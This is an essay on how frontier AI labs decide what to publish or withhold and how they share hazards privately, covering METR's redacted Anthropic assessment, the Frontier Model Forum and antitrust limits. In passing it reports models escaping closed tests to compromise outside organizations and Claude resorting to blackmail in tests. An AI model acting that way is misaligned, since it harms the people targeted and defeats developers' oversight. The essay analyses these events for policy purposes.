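Suppose a company finds a way to train AI models with half the usual computing power. If it publishes the method, rivals will catch up sooner, and may build dangerous models before anyone is ready for them. A company that cares only about profit will keep the method secret, and so will one that cares only about safety. From outside, the two look the same. (The suspicion that Anthropic restricted Mythos for publicity was a different one, since publicity requires telling people.)

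Safety and commercial motives can also coincide. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) argues that withholding research could widen the gap between the leading laboratories and their competitors, giving the leaders more time to work on safety, provided the leaders are relatively responsible. A company that accepts this argument will think that protecting its lead protects the public, and it will probably consider itself responsible. Outsiders therefore learn less from its sincerity than from whether it does anything that a company interested only in its lead would not do.

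### Five tests

Sacrifice is the hardest sign of restraint to fake. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a company that keeps a training method secret gives up little except scientific credit and gains a good deal.

A company can also say in advance what it will withhold and why, which stops it from choosing a convenient reason afterwards. But such a statement is easy to make, and a vague one could justify withholding almost anything.

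An end date helps distinguish restraint from commercial secrecy if the date depends on the danger, as when security researchers keep a flaw private while the vendor repairs it. A fixed delay of a few months fits a commercial motive at least as well as a safety motive, because a lead over rivals usually fades with time and many dangers don't.

If outsiders with no commercial stake can see the material, they can judge whether it is dangerous. Companies often show trade secrets to outsiders under confidentiality agreements, so an organization's willingness to allow such a review proves little about its motives, but refusing all reviewers would be suspicious.

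A company that withholds only dangerous results should still publish embarrassing ones. Checking whether it does can identify companies that are protecting their reputation, but not those that are keeping a method from competitors.

### GPT-4 and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's test scores but not its size, training data, training method or computing power. It cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Four years earlier, OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 model but disclosed its size.

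OpenAI had given advance notice only of the safety reason. Its 2018 charter said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. OpenAI set no end date for withholding the details, and it could sell access to GPT-4 while rivals worked out the methods for themselves. It said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against openness, but it did not name them. It did publish examples of harmful answers from an early version of the model. This looks like commercial secrecy with some concern for safety, which roughly matches Sutskever's account.

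The evidence about Google DeepMind comes from journalism. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals such as GPT-4.

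DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had given a safety reason in advance. In a TIME interview quoted by Wasil and colleagues, he compared some AI researchers to experimentalists who don't realize they are holding dangerous material, and suggested the industry might have to stop publishing openly. But "strategic" doesn't usually describe dangerous research, and a paper showing that Gemini scored poorly would seldom help anyone cause harm. If the former researchers were right, the policy fails the test on embarrassing results. However, they may have had grievances, and it is hard to say how often this happened without a list of the delayed papers. The six-month limit at least means that other scientists eventually get the work.

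### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

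Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Without this material, readers can't check the main conclusion. The public benchmark scores suggest a speedup of about 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing them give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

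Anthropic gave good advance notice of its restraint. By 2023 it had said that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. It also gave outsiders a great deal of access, including to internal data and interviews with staff. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

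The outside check had gaps, however. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned METR check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

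The evidence on embarrassing results is mixed but mostly favorable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their October review of its August risk report but made no redactions. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

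By contrast, in the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But disclosing this uncertainty would hardly have helped a rival train a model, so the stated reason for the later redactions can't explain why Anthropic left it out.

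Companies seem to accept unflattering reviews more easily than reviews that reveal how they build models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes, and apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. This pattern fits both restraint and commercial secrecy, because a method for faster research is what competitors would most like to have and what would most speed up a race that Anthropic calls dangerous.

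Anthropic has cited both commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers as reasons for withholding the same material. On December 4, its head for the UK and Ireland refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

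Byrne's request is a useful test because a committee of MPs doesn't train AI models, so a confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak whether its motive was restraint or commercial secrecy, so a second refusal wouldn't reveal which it was, but agreeing would show that it was not using secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wanted the US Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version.

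| Test | GPT-4 report, 2023 | DeepMind's delays, 2025 | METR redactions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company pay a cost? | Little | Little, though its researchers lost credit | Little |
| Did it give the reason in advance? | Safety yes, competition no | Only a general safety concern | Yes |
| Was there an end date? | No | Six months | No |
| Did outsiders see the material? | Planned, but unclear who | No sign of it | METR did, MPs did not |
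| Did it publish embarrassing results? | Some | Reportedly held some back | Mostly |

Anthropic has the strongest case of the three companies, but none of them gave up much by withholding research, so the most reliable test supports none of them. Anthropic's decision to delay training a new model by at least six weeks is better evidence of its sincerity. If faster AI research is dangerous, a company shows its concern more convincingly by slowing its own research than by hiding it from others.

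### What Anthropic chose to publish

On the same day as the letter to Parliament, Anthropic's chief science officer published information the company could easily have kept secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's pretraining loss curve, which shows how much its models have improved at predicting text before further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's curve the month before, and Kaplan wrote that Anthropic was "responding in kind". Pachocki had suggested that each laboratory use such measurements to set limits it would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

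Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders' estimates were typically too high. This probably helps rivals a little. Any that had attributed Anthropic's lead to enormous computing power now know that better methods account for more of it than they thought and are worth looking for.

Anthropic doesn't withhold everything that might speed up a competitor. It published figures showing how good its models are and roughly what went into them, but not how to make them. That choice makes sense for a company worried about a race, but a company worried about its market share might well make the same one, particularly if it wanted rivals to accept common limits.

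### When competition favors publishing

Competition can push companies toward openness as well as secrecy. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing research can attract investors and talented researchers. They cite Ben Cottier's study of nine models similar to GPT-3, which found that even leading companies almost always published their models' designs and training settings.

Cottier tried to estimate how much these details helped imitators. Knowing GPT-3's training settings probably saved about 8% of the computing cost of copying it, or $440,000, though the plausible range was 1% to 20%. It probably shortened EleutherAI's project by about two weeks. The training code, which OpenAI withheld, would have helped more. With it, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner, but Meta, which had more skilled staff, would have gained only about two weeks. These are one researcher's informed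 guesses, but the comparison makes sense, because the code would have spared a group of volunteers a lot of difficult engineering.

In 2022, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the leading laboratories would become more closed in the following years. Soon afterward, the GPT-4 report omitted the details that companies had almost always published.

Companies that keep a model secret still publish results that show what it can do. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That was about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The manuscripts let mathematicians check the proofs and show customers and investors how capable the model is, without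 giving rivals the model itself.

Publishing the manuscripts and withholding the model may therefore serve the same commercial interest, so a company that publicizes its achievements gives no better evidence of acting for the public good than one that keeps its methods secret.

### Does useful safety research stay unpublished?

Secrecy is harder to defend when the withheld work would make other companies' models safer. The evidence that companies withhold such work is mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said it was getting harder to have papers approved, especially those that identified a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, had mostly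 been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers also described considerable freedom to publish, although one said teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The effort of preparing work for publication may be the main reason companies leave safety research unpublished. Much of this research consists of small improvements or failed experiments that are useful inside a company but not worth months of polishing for a journal. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a safety technique, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. A company that withheld a similar advance today could truthfully call it either safety research or a trade secret.

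Still, companies have reasons to withhold even purely protective work. They can advertise a safer model to business customers, and a paper about a model's bad behavior may bring hostile headlines, as Anthropic found in 2025 when it published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This finding makes the anecdotes more believable, though it doesn't show that AI companies do the same.

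Outsiders can't count the papers a laboratory chose not to write. Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. An auditor could then compare what a laboratory withheld in a given year with its stated reasons. If most of the withheld safety findings would have helped rivals protect their users without helping attackers, the laboratory would need to explain why it withheld them. A laboratory could leave its most awkward findings out of the repository, but it would have to do so before knowing what the auditor would ask.

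### Would publishing everything slow the race?

Anthropic redacts on the assumption that helping rivals go faster makes the world more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses an economic model to show how helping rivals go faster could make the world less dangerous if every laboratory published everything.

In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing to use to make AI more capable. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up. The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each laboratory has a hurdle, the amount of hazard a month's delay must remove before it will accept the delay.

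For a racing laboratory, the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, it is only *r*, or 0.25%. A month's delay that removed 1% would therefore be worthwhile for the industry, but no laboratory would choose it alone.

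The difference of about eight percentage points is the racing wedge. Half a point arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from competition for the market.

Publishing every finding immediately would remove both parts. No laboratory could get ahead, so speed would no longer win customers from rivals. All three would also advance together, so each would have to weigh all of the shared danger against its own impatience.

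| | Share of computing spent on capabilities | Time to reach top-level AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Everyone publishes everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The size of the wedge is largely an assumption. The model assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% of their computing on capabilities, then sets the strength of competition to match that figure. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. The model also holds safety spending fixed, ignores income from customers along the way, and includes only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of people using published methods to cause harm on purpose.

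Real publication is also slower and less complete. With *κ* at 0.075, a six-month embargo like DeepMind's would give the publishing laboratory a head start that multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Anything a laboratory kept private would give it another reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read whatever American companies published without publishing anything themselves.

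The result weakens the claim that withholding methods slows the race, because private methods also let one company get ahead. It doesn't show that Anthropic should have published METR's evidence unilaterally, since rivals would have gained from it while keeping their own findings private, and the contest would have continued.

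## What can frontier AI developers tell one another in private?

A developer that keeps a hazard from the public usually keeps it from its rivals as well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had escaped from closed tests and reached the internet. According to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, Anthropic's models had compromised three organizations as far back as April, about three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic may not have known this in April, but if it had, a private warning might have led OpenAI to check its own test environments in time, without giving attackers any information.

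### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The company confirms that it works, decides how much detail other developers need, and sends a warning to a security team at each of them. Each recipient tries the prompt on its own models and blocks it if it works. A warning that leaves out the prompt may be too vague to test, and one that reaches the wrong department may not lead to any action.

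The sender takes most of the risk, because any recipient could leak the warning. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with twenty. A recipient could also use the information to improve its own products. Receiving a warning has a disadvantage too, since a company that ignores one can't later claim it didn't know.

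The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It adds that companies will share less if taking part requires them to file reports with a regulator.

The competitive risk of sharing information depends on what is shared. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a rival that learns of it can protect its users without gaining much else. Rivals warned that a model has acquired a dangerous new skill learn that the skill is possible, which may help them reproduce it. Google's announcement about its quantum circuits may have helped rivals in this way. Companies should therefore be more willing to share jailbreaks than news of what their unreleased models can do.

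Private warnings between AI developers also lack the threat of publication that makes disclosure deadlines for software flaws work. If the recipient does nothing, the sender can complain, but the two have no agreed date after which the sender can publish.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies launched in July 2023 to work together on safety and security. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum describes in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

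| Kind of information | Examples | What a recipient might do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Test its own models and block the attack |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how | Watch for the same attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | Test its own models for the same ability |

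Members can use what they receive only for safety and security, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. They can use it to generate training data only to fix a known safety gap. These limits are easier to follow when the information is about a jailbreak than when it is about a capability, because staff who learn that a rival's model can do something new can't forget it when they return to their ordinary work.

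While developing the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by notifying researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures under the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and hacking questions that could have good or bad purposes.

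Members may also have used the Forum to counter distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies doing this. In June, the Forum's director told Congress that distillation is a safety concern because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But stopping distillation also protects the companies' lead, so they would have reason to cooperate even if they cared only about profit.

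It is hard to say how much good the agreement has done. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no count of warnings and no example of an attack that a warning had prevented. The full agreement is not public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how anyone would enforce it. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 seem to fit the third category, but it is unclear whether the other four members heard about them through the Forum.

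The same commenter suggested that companies could use a private channel to share safety research they are reluctant to publish. Their lawyers and publicists might let them send an awkward result to five rivals even if they wouldn't approve a public paper. That would reduce one harm of secrecy, though only for members of the channel.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Six companies can warn one another, but they can't protect a power grid or develop a vaccine. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a channel that would also reach the people who can, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A finder, such as an AI company or an outside tester, would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, so that they have as much time as possible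 to respond before the capability becomes public. Unlike Breit's wartime committee, which mostly decided what to keep out of print, this coordinator would decide whom to tell.

In one of the paper's two examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies then use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. The other example concerns an improved open-source tool that helps people design pathogens. Defenders can't restrict access to the tool, but they can follow its progress and gradually prepare countermeasures.

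O'Brien and colleagues identified several obstacles. Finders had reasons not to report, and nobody had agreed on which capabilities were dangerous. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, to avoid blame for omissions, or too little, for fear that a report would fall outside legal protections. No agency was clearly responsible for some risks, such as models acting autonomously or deceiving people. A coordinator that received a report about one of these risks might have nobody to send it to, much as no agency wanted to distribute the H5N1 details.

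The government has built only part of this system and dismantled another part. The proposal would have strengthened a reporting requirement in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle on July 14.

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs. It is not designed to receive reports that a model has become dangerous, and no comparable body appears to exist for biology or autonomy. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect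 sensitive data. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, because few of the open-source flaws that Mythos found had patches by May.

### Review by the government before release

The same executive order created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models early. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Some accounts instead say that developers submit a model 30 days before its public release. If a company gives selected partners a head start,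 as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government's review comes before that head start, and the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates using a classified test of hacking ability. A model dangerous only in biology would therefore not be covered. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, whereas Anthropic itself chose its first partners for Mythos. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

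OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The administration finalized the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer outside the discussions may not know what its rivals have agreed to.

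The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only", and recent events support that description. In June the government forced Anthropic to switch off two models. PYMNTS reported that it then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Neither action used the new scheme, but any company thinking of declining a review would remember them. Companies are still legally free to decline.

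The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies that take part may face probing questions from officials about a model's design, training data and safety tests, and that hackers may target a government store of these details. It adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out.

Officials won't necessarily warn a developer's rivals about what the review finds. Each developer deals with the government separately, and the order requires officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

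### Which conversations could break antitrust law?

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were modeling the body on the organization that oversees American brokers and investment firms. An OpenAI executive said the companies had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

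Three days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

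US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay a model on its own without breaking that rule, and several companies can independently hold the same opinion. The subscribers therefore have to show that the leaders' statements were part of an agreement. Companies can also jointly ask the government to impose limits on them all, because the law generally protects joint lobbying by competitors.

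Antitrust risk also depends on what companies tell one another. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from information about prices, output or business plans. Applying that distinction to AI gives a rough ranking, by antitrust risk, of the kinds of information developers might share.

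| What rivals exchange | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak or an attacker's methods | Low | It helps each company protect its users and limits nobody's sales |
| Common safety tests and standards | Moderate | Large companies could set standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet |
| Planned release dates or training runs | High | Companies could use them to avoid competing |
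| A promise to delay a model if rivals do | Highest | It reduces what customers can buy |

The last kind of agreement may be illegal even if it is well intended. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

The Forum's agreement mostly covers exchanges that carry little antitrust risk. But in an assurance game, a laboratory deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether its rivals will too, which is among the riskiest topics for them to discuss. Antitrust law therefore hinders reciprocity much more than it hinders technical warnings. A promise to withhold a dangerous method should be legally safer than a promise to delay a product, because customers lose less, but a court might still ask whether the companies were really protecting their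 lead.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole also asked Congress for clear guidance, on export controls as well as antitrust. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about jailbreaks and safety tests, where companies mainly need reassurance, so Altman seems right that this work can go ahead. It would do less for an agreement to slow down, since customers can sue regardless of what regulators have said. Amodei's waiver could help with such an agreement if Congress wrote it into law, but a waiver broad enough to cover delays might also protect an ordinary cartel.

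### What states require

Some disclosures that used to be voluntary are now compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main state laws.

| State | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
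| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Hiding a serious incident no longer counts as voluntary restraint in California, because the law requires covered developers to report it, and the same will be true in New York from January.

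Telling a rival about a hazard is still voluntary. Companies normally send incident reports to the authorities, and other developers may never see them. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, or a worrying result from an internal test, may not count as an incident. The Forum argues that private channels suit these early signs better, because an authority that received every near miss could overlook the serious cases. That argument is reasonable, but also convenient for companies that would prefer fewer reports. The Forum's warning about rushed deadlines is easier to accept, since after 72 hours a company may know that something went wrong but not why.

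### A disclosure ladder for safety research

Companies that withhold safety research leave outsiders unable to check their claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was very small and only one person assessed it, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon. Navaie proposed four levels of disclosure so that researchers with dangerous or commercially sensitive material would not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

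| Level | What happens to the research |
|---|---|
| 0, public | The researcher releases code, data, tests and overall results |
| 1, redacted | The researcher publishes the work without dangerous details and records the reason |
| 2, controlled access | Approved outsiders receive the sensitive parts so that they can check them |
| 3, delayed release | The researcher announces that the work exists, and releases it when the risk has fallen |

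A researcher can combine the last three levels. A company might publish a redacted paper now, let two outside teams see the full version, and release the rest in a year.

The researcher would share the decision with a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would describe who could misuse the work, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or limited access would reduce it. It would also choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. It could not approve the restriction if any of these parts were missing. Its members would sign a public record of the kinds of material they had withheld, and anyone could appeal to a new committee.

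Navaie's rules would have improved Anthropic's handling of METR's assessment. Anthropic gave METR the evidence (as at level 2) and published a redacted version (as at level 1), but set no date for reconsidering the redactions. The rules would have required such a date and made named people defend what they removed.

Navaie thinks that recording a restriction and its basic reason would not defeat its purpose. This is probably true of most safety research, but the record could draw attention to a hazard that nobody else was looking for. A committee might then do better to tell a few defenders first and record the decision publicly later. The ladder also does nothing to make rivals adopt it, and a company that adopted it alone would expose more of its decisions to criticism than its competitors did.

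### Who is outside the channels?

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does xAI, though the antitrust lawsuit names its parent company's AI business. Universities, which build most biological AI models, aren't members either. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership, but it is unclear whether it has.

The federal framework has little influence over foreign companies. A source told Axios that it depends on developers wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework also says it does not restrict open models after their release. An American company could let officials test an open-weight model before publishing it, but Moonshot has no obvious reason to do the same with Kimi.

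Including Chinese developers in private warnings would have some value, because their models may share weaknesses with American ones and people use them worldwide. But it would be awkward, since American companies have reportedly used the Forum to defend themselves against those developers. A company might reasonably send Moonshot a jailbreak but not a description of a new hacking ability.

Warnings also achieve less when the recipient publishes its models' weights. OpenAI can block a jailbreak on its own servers for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.
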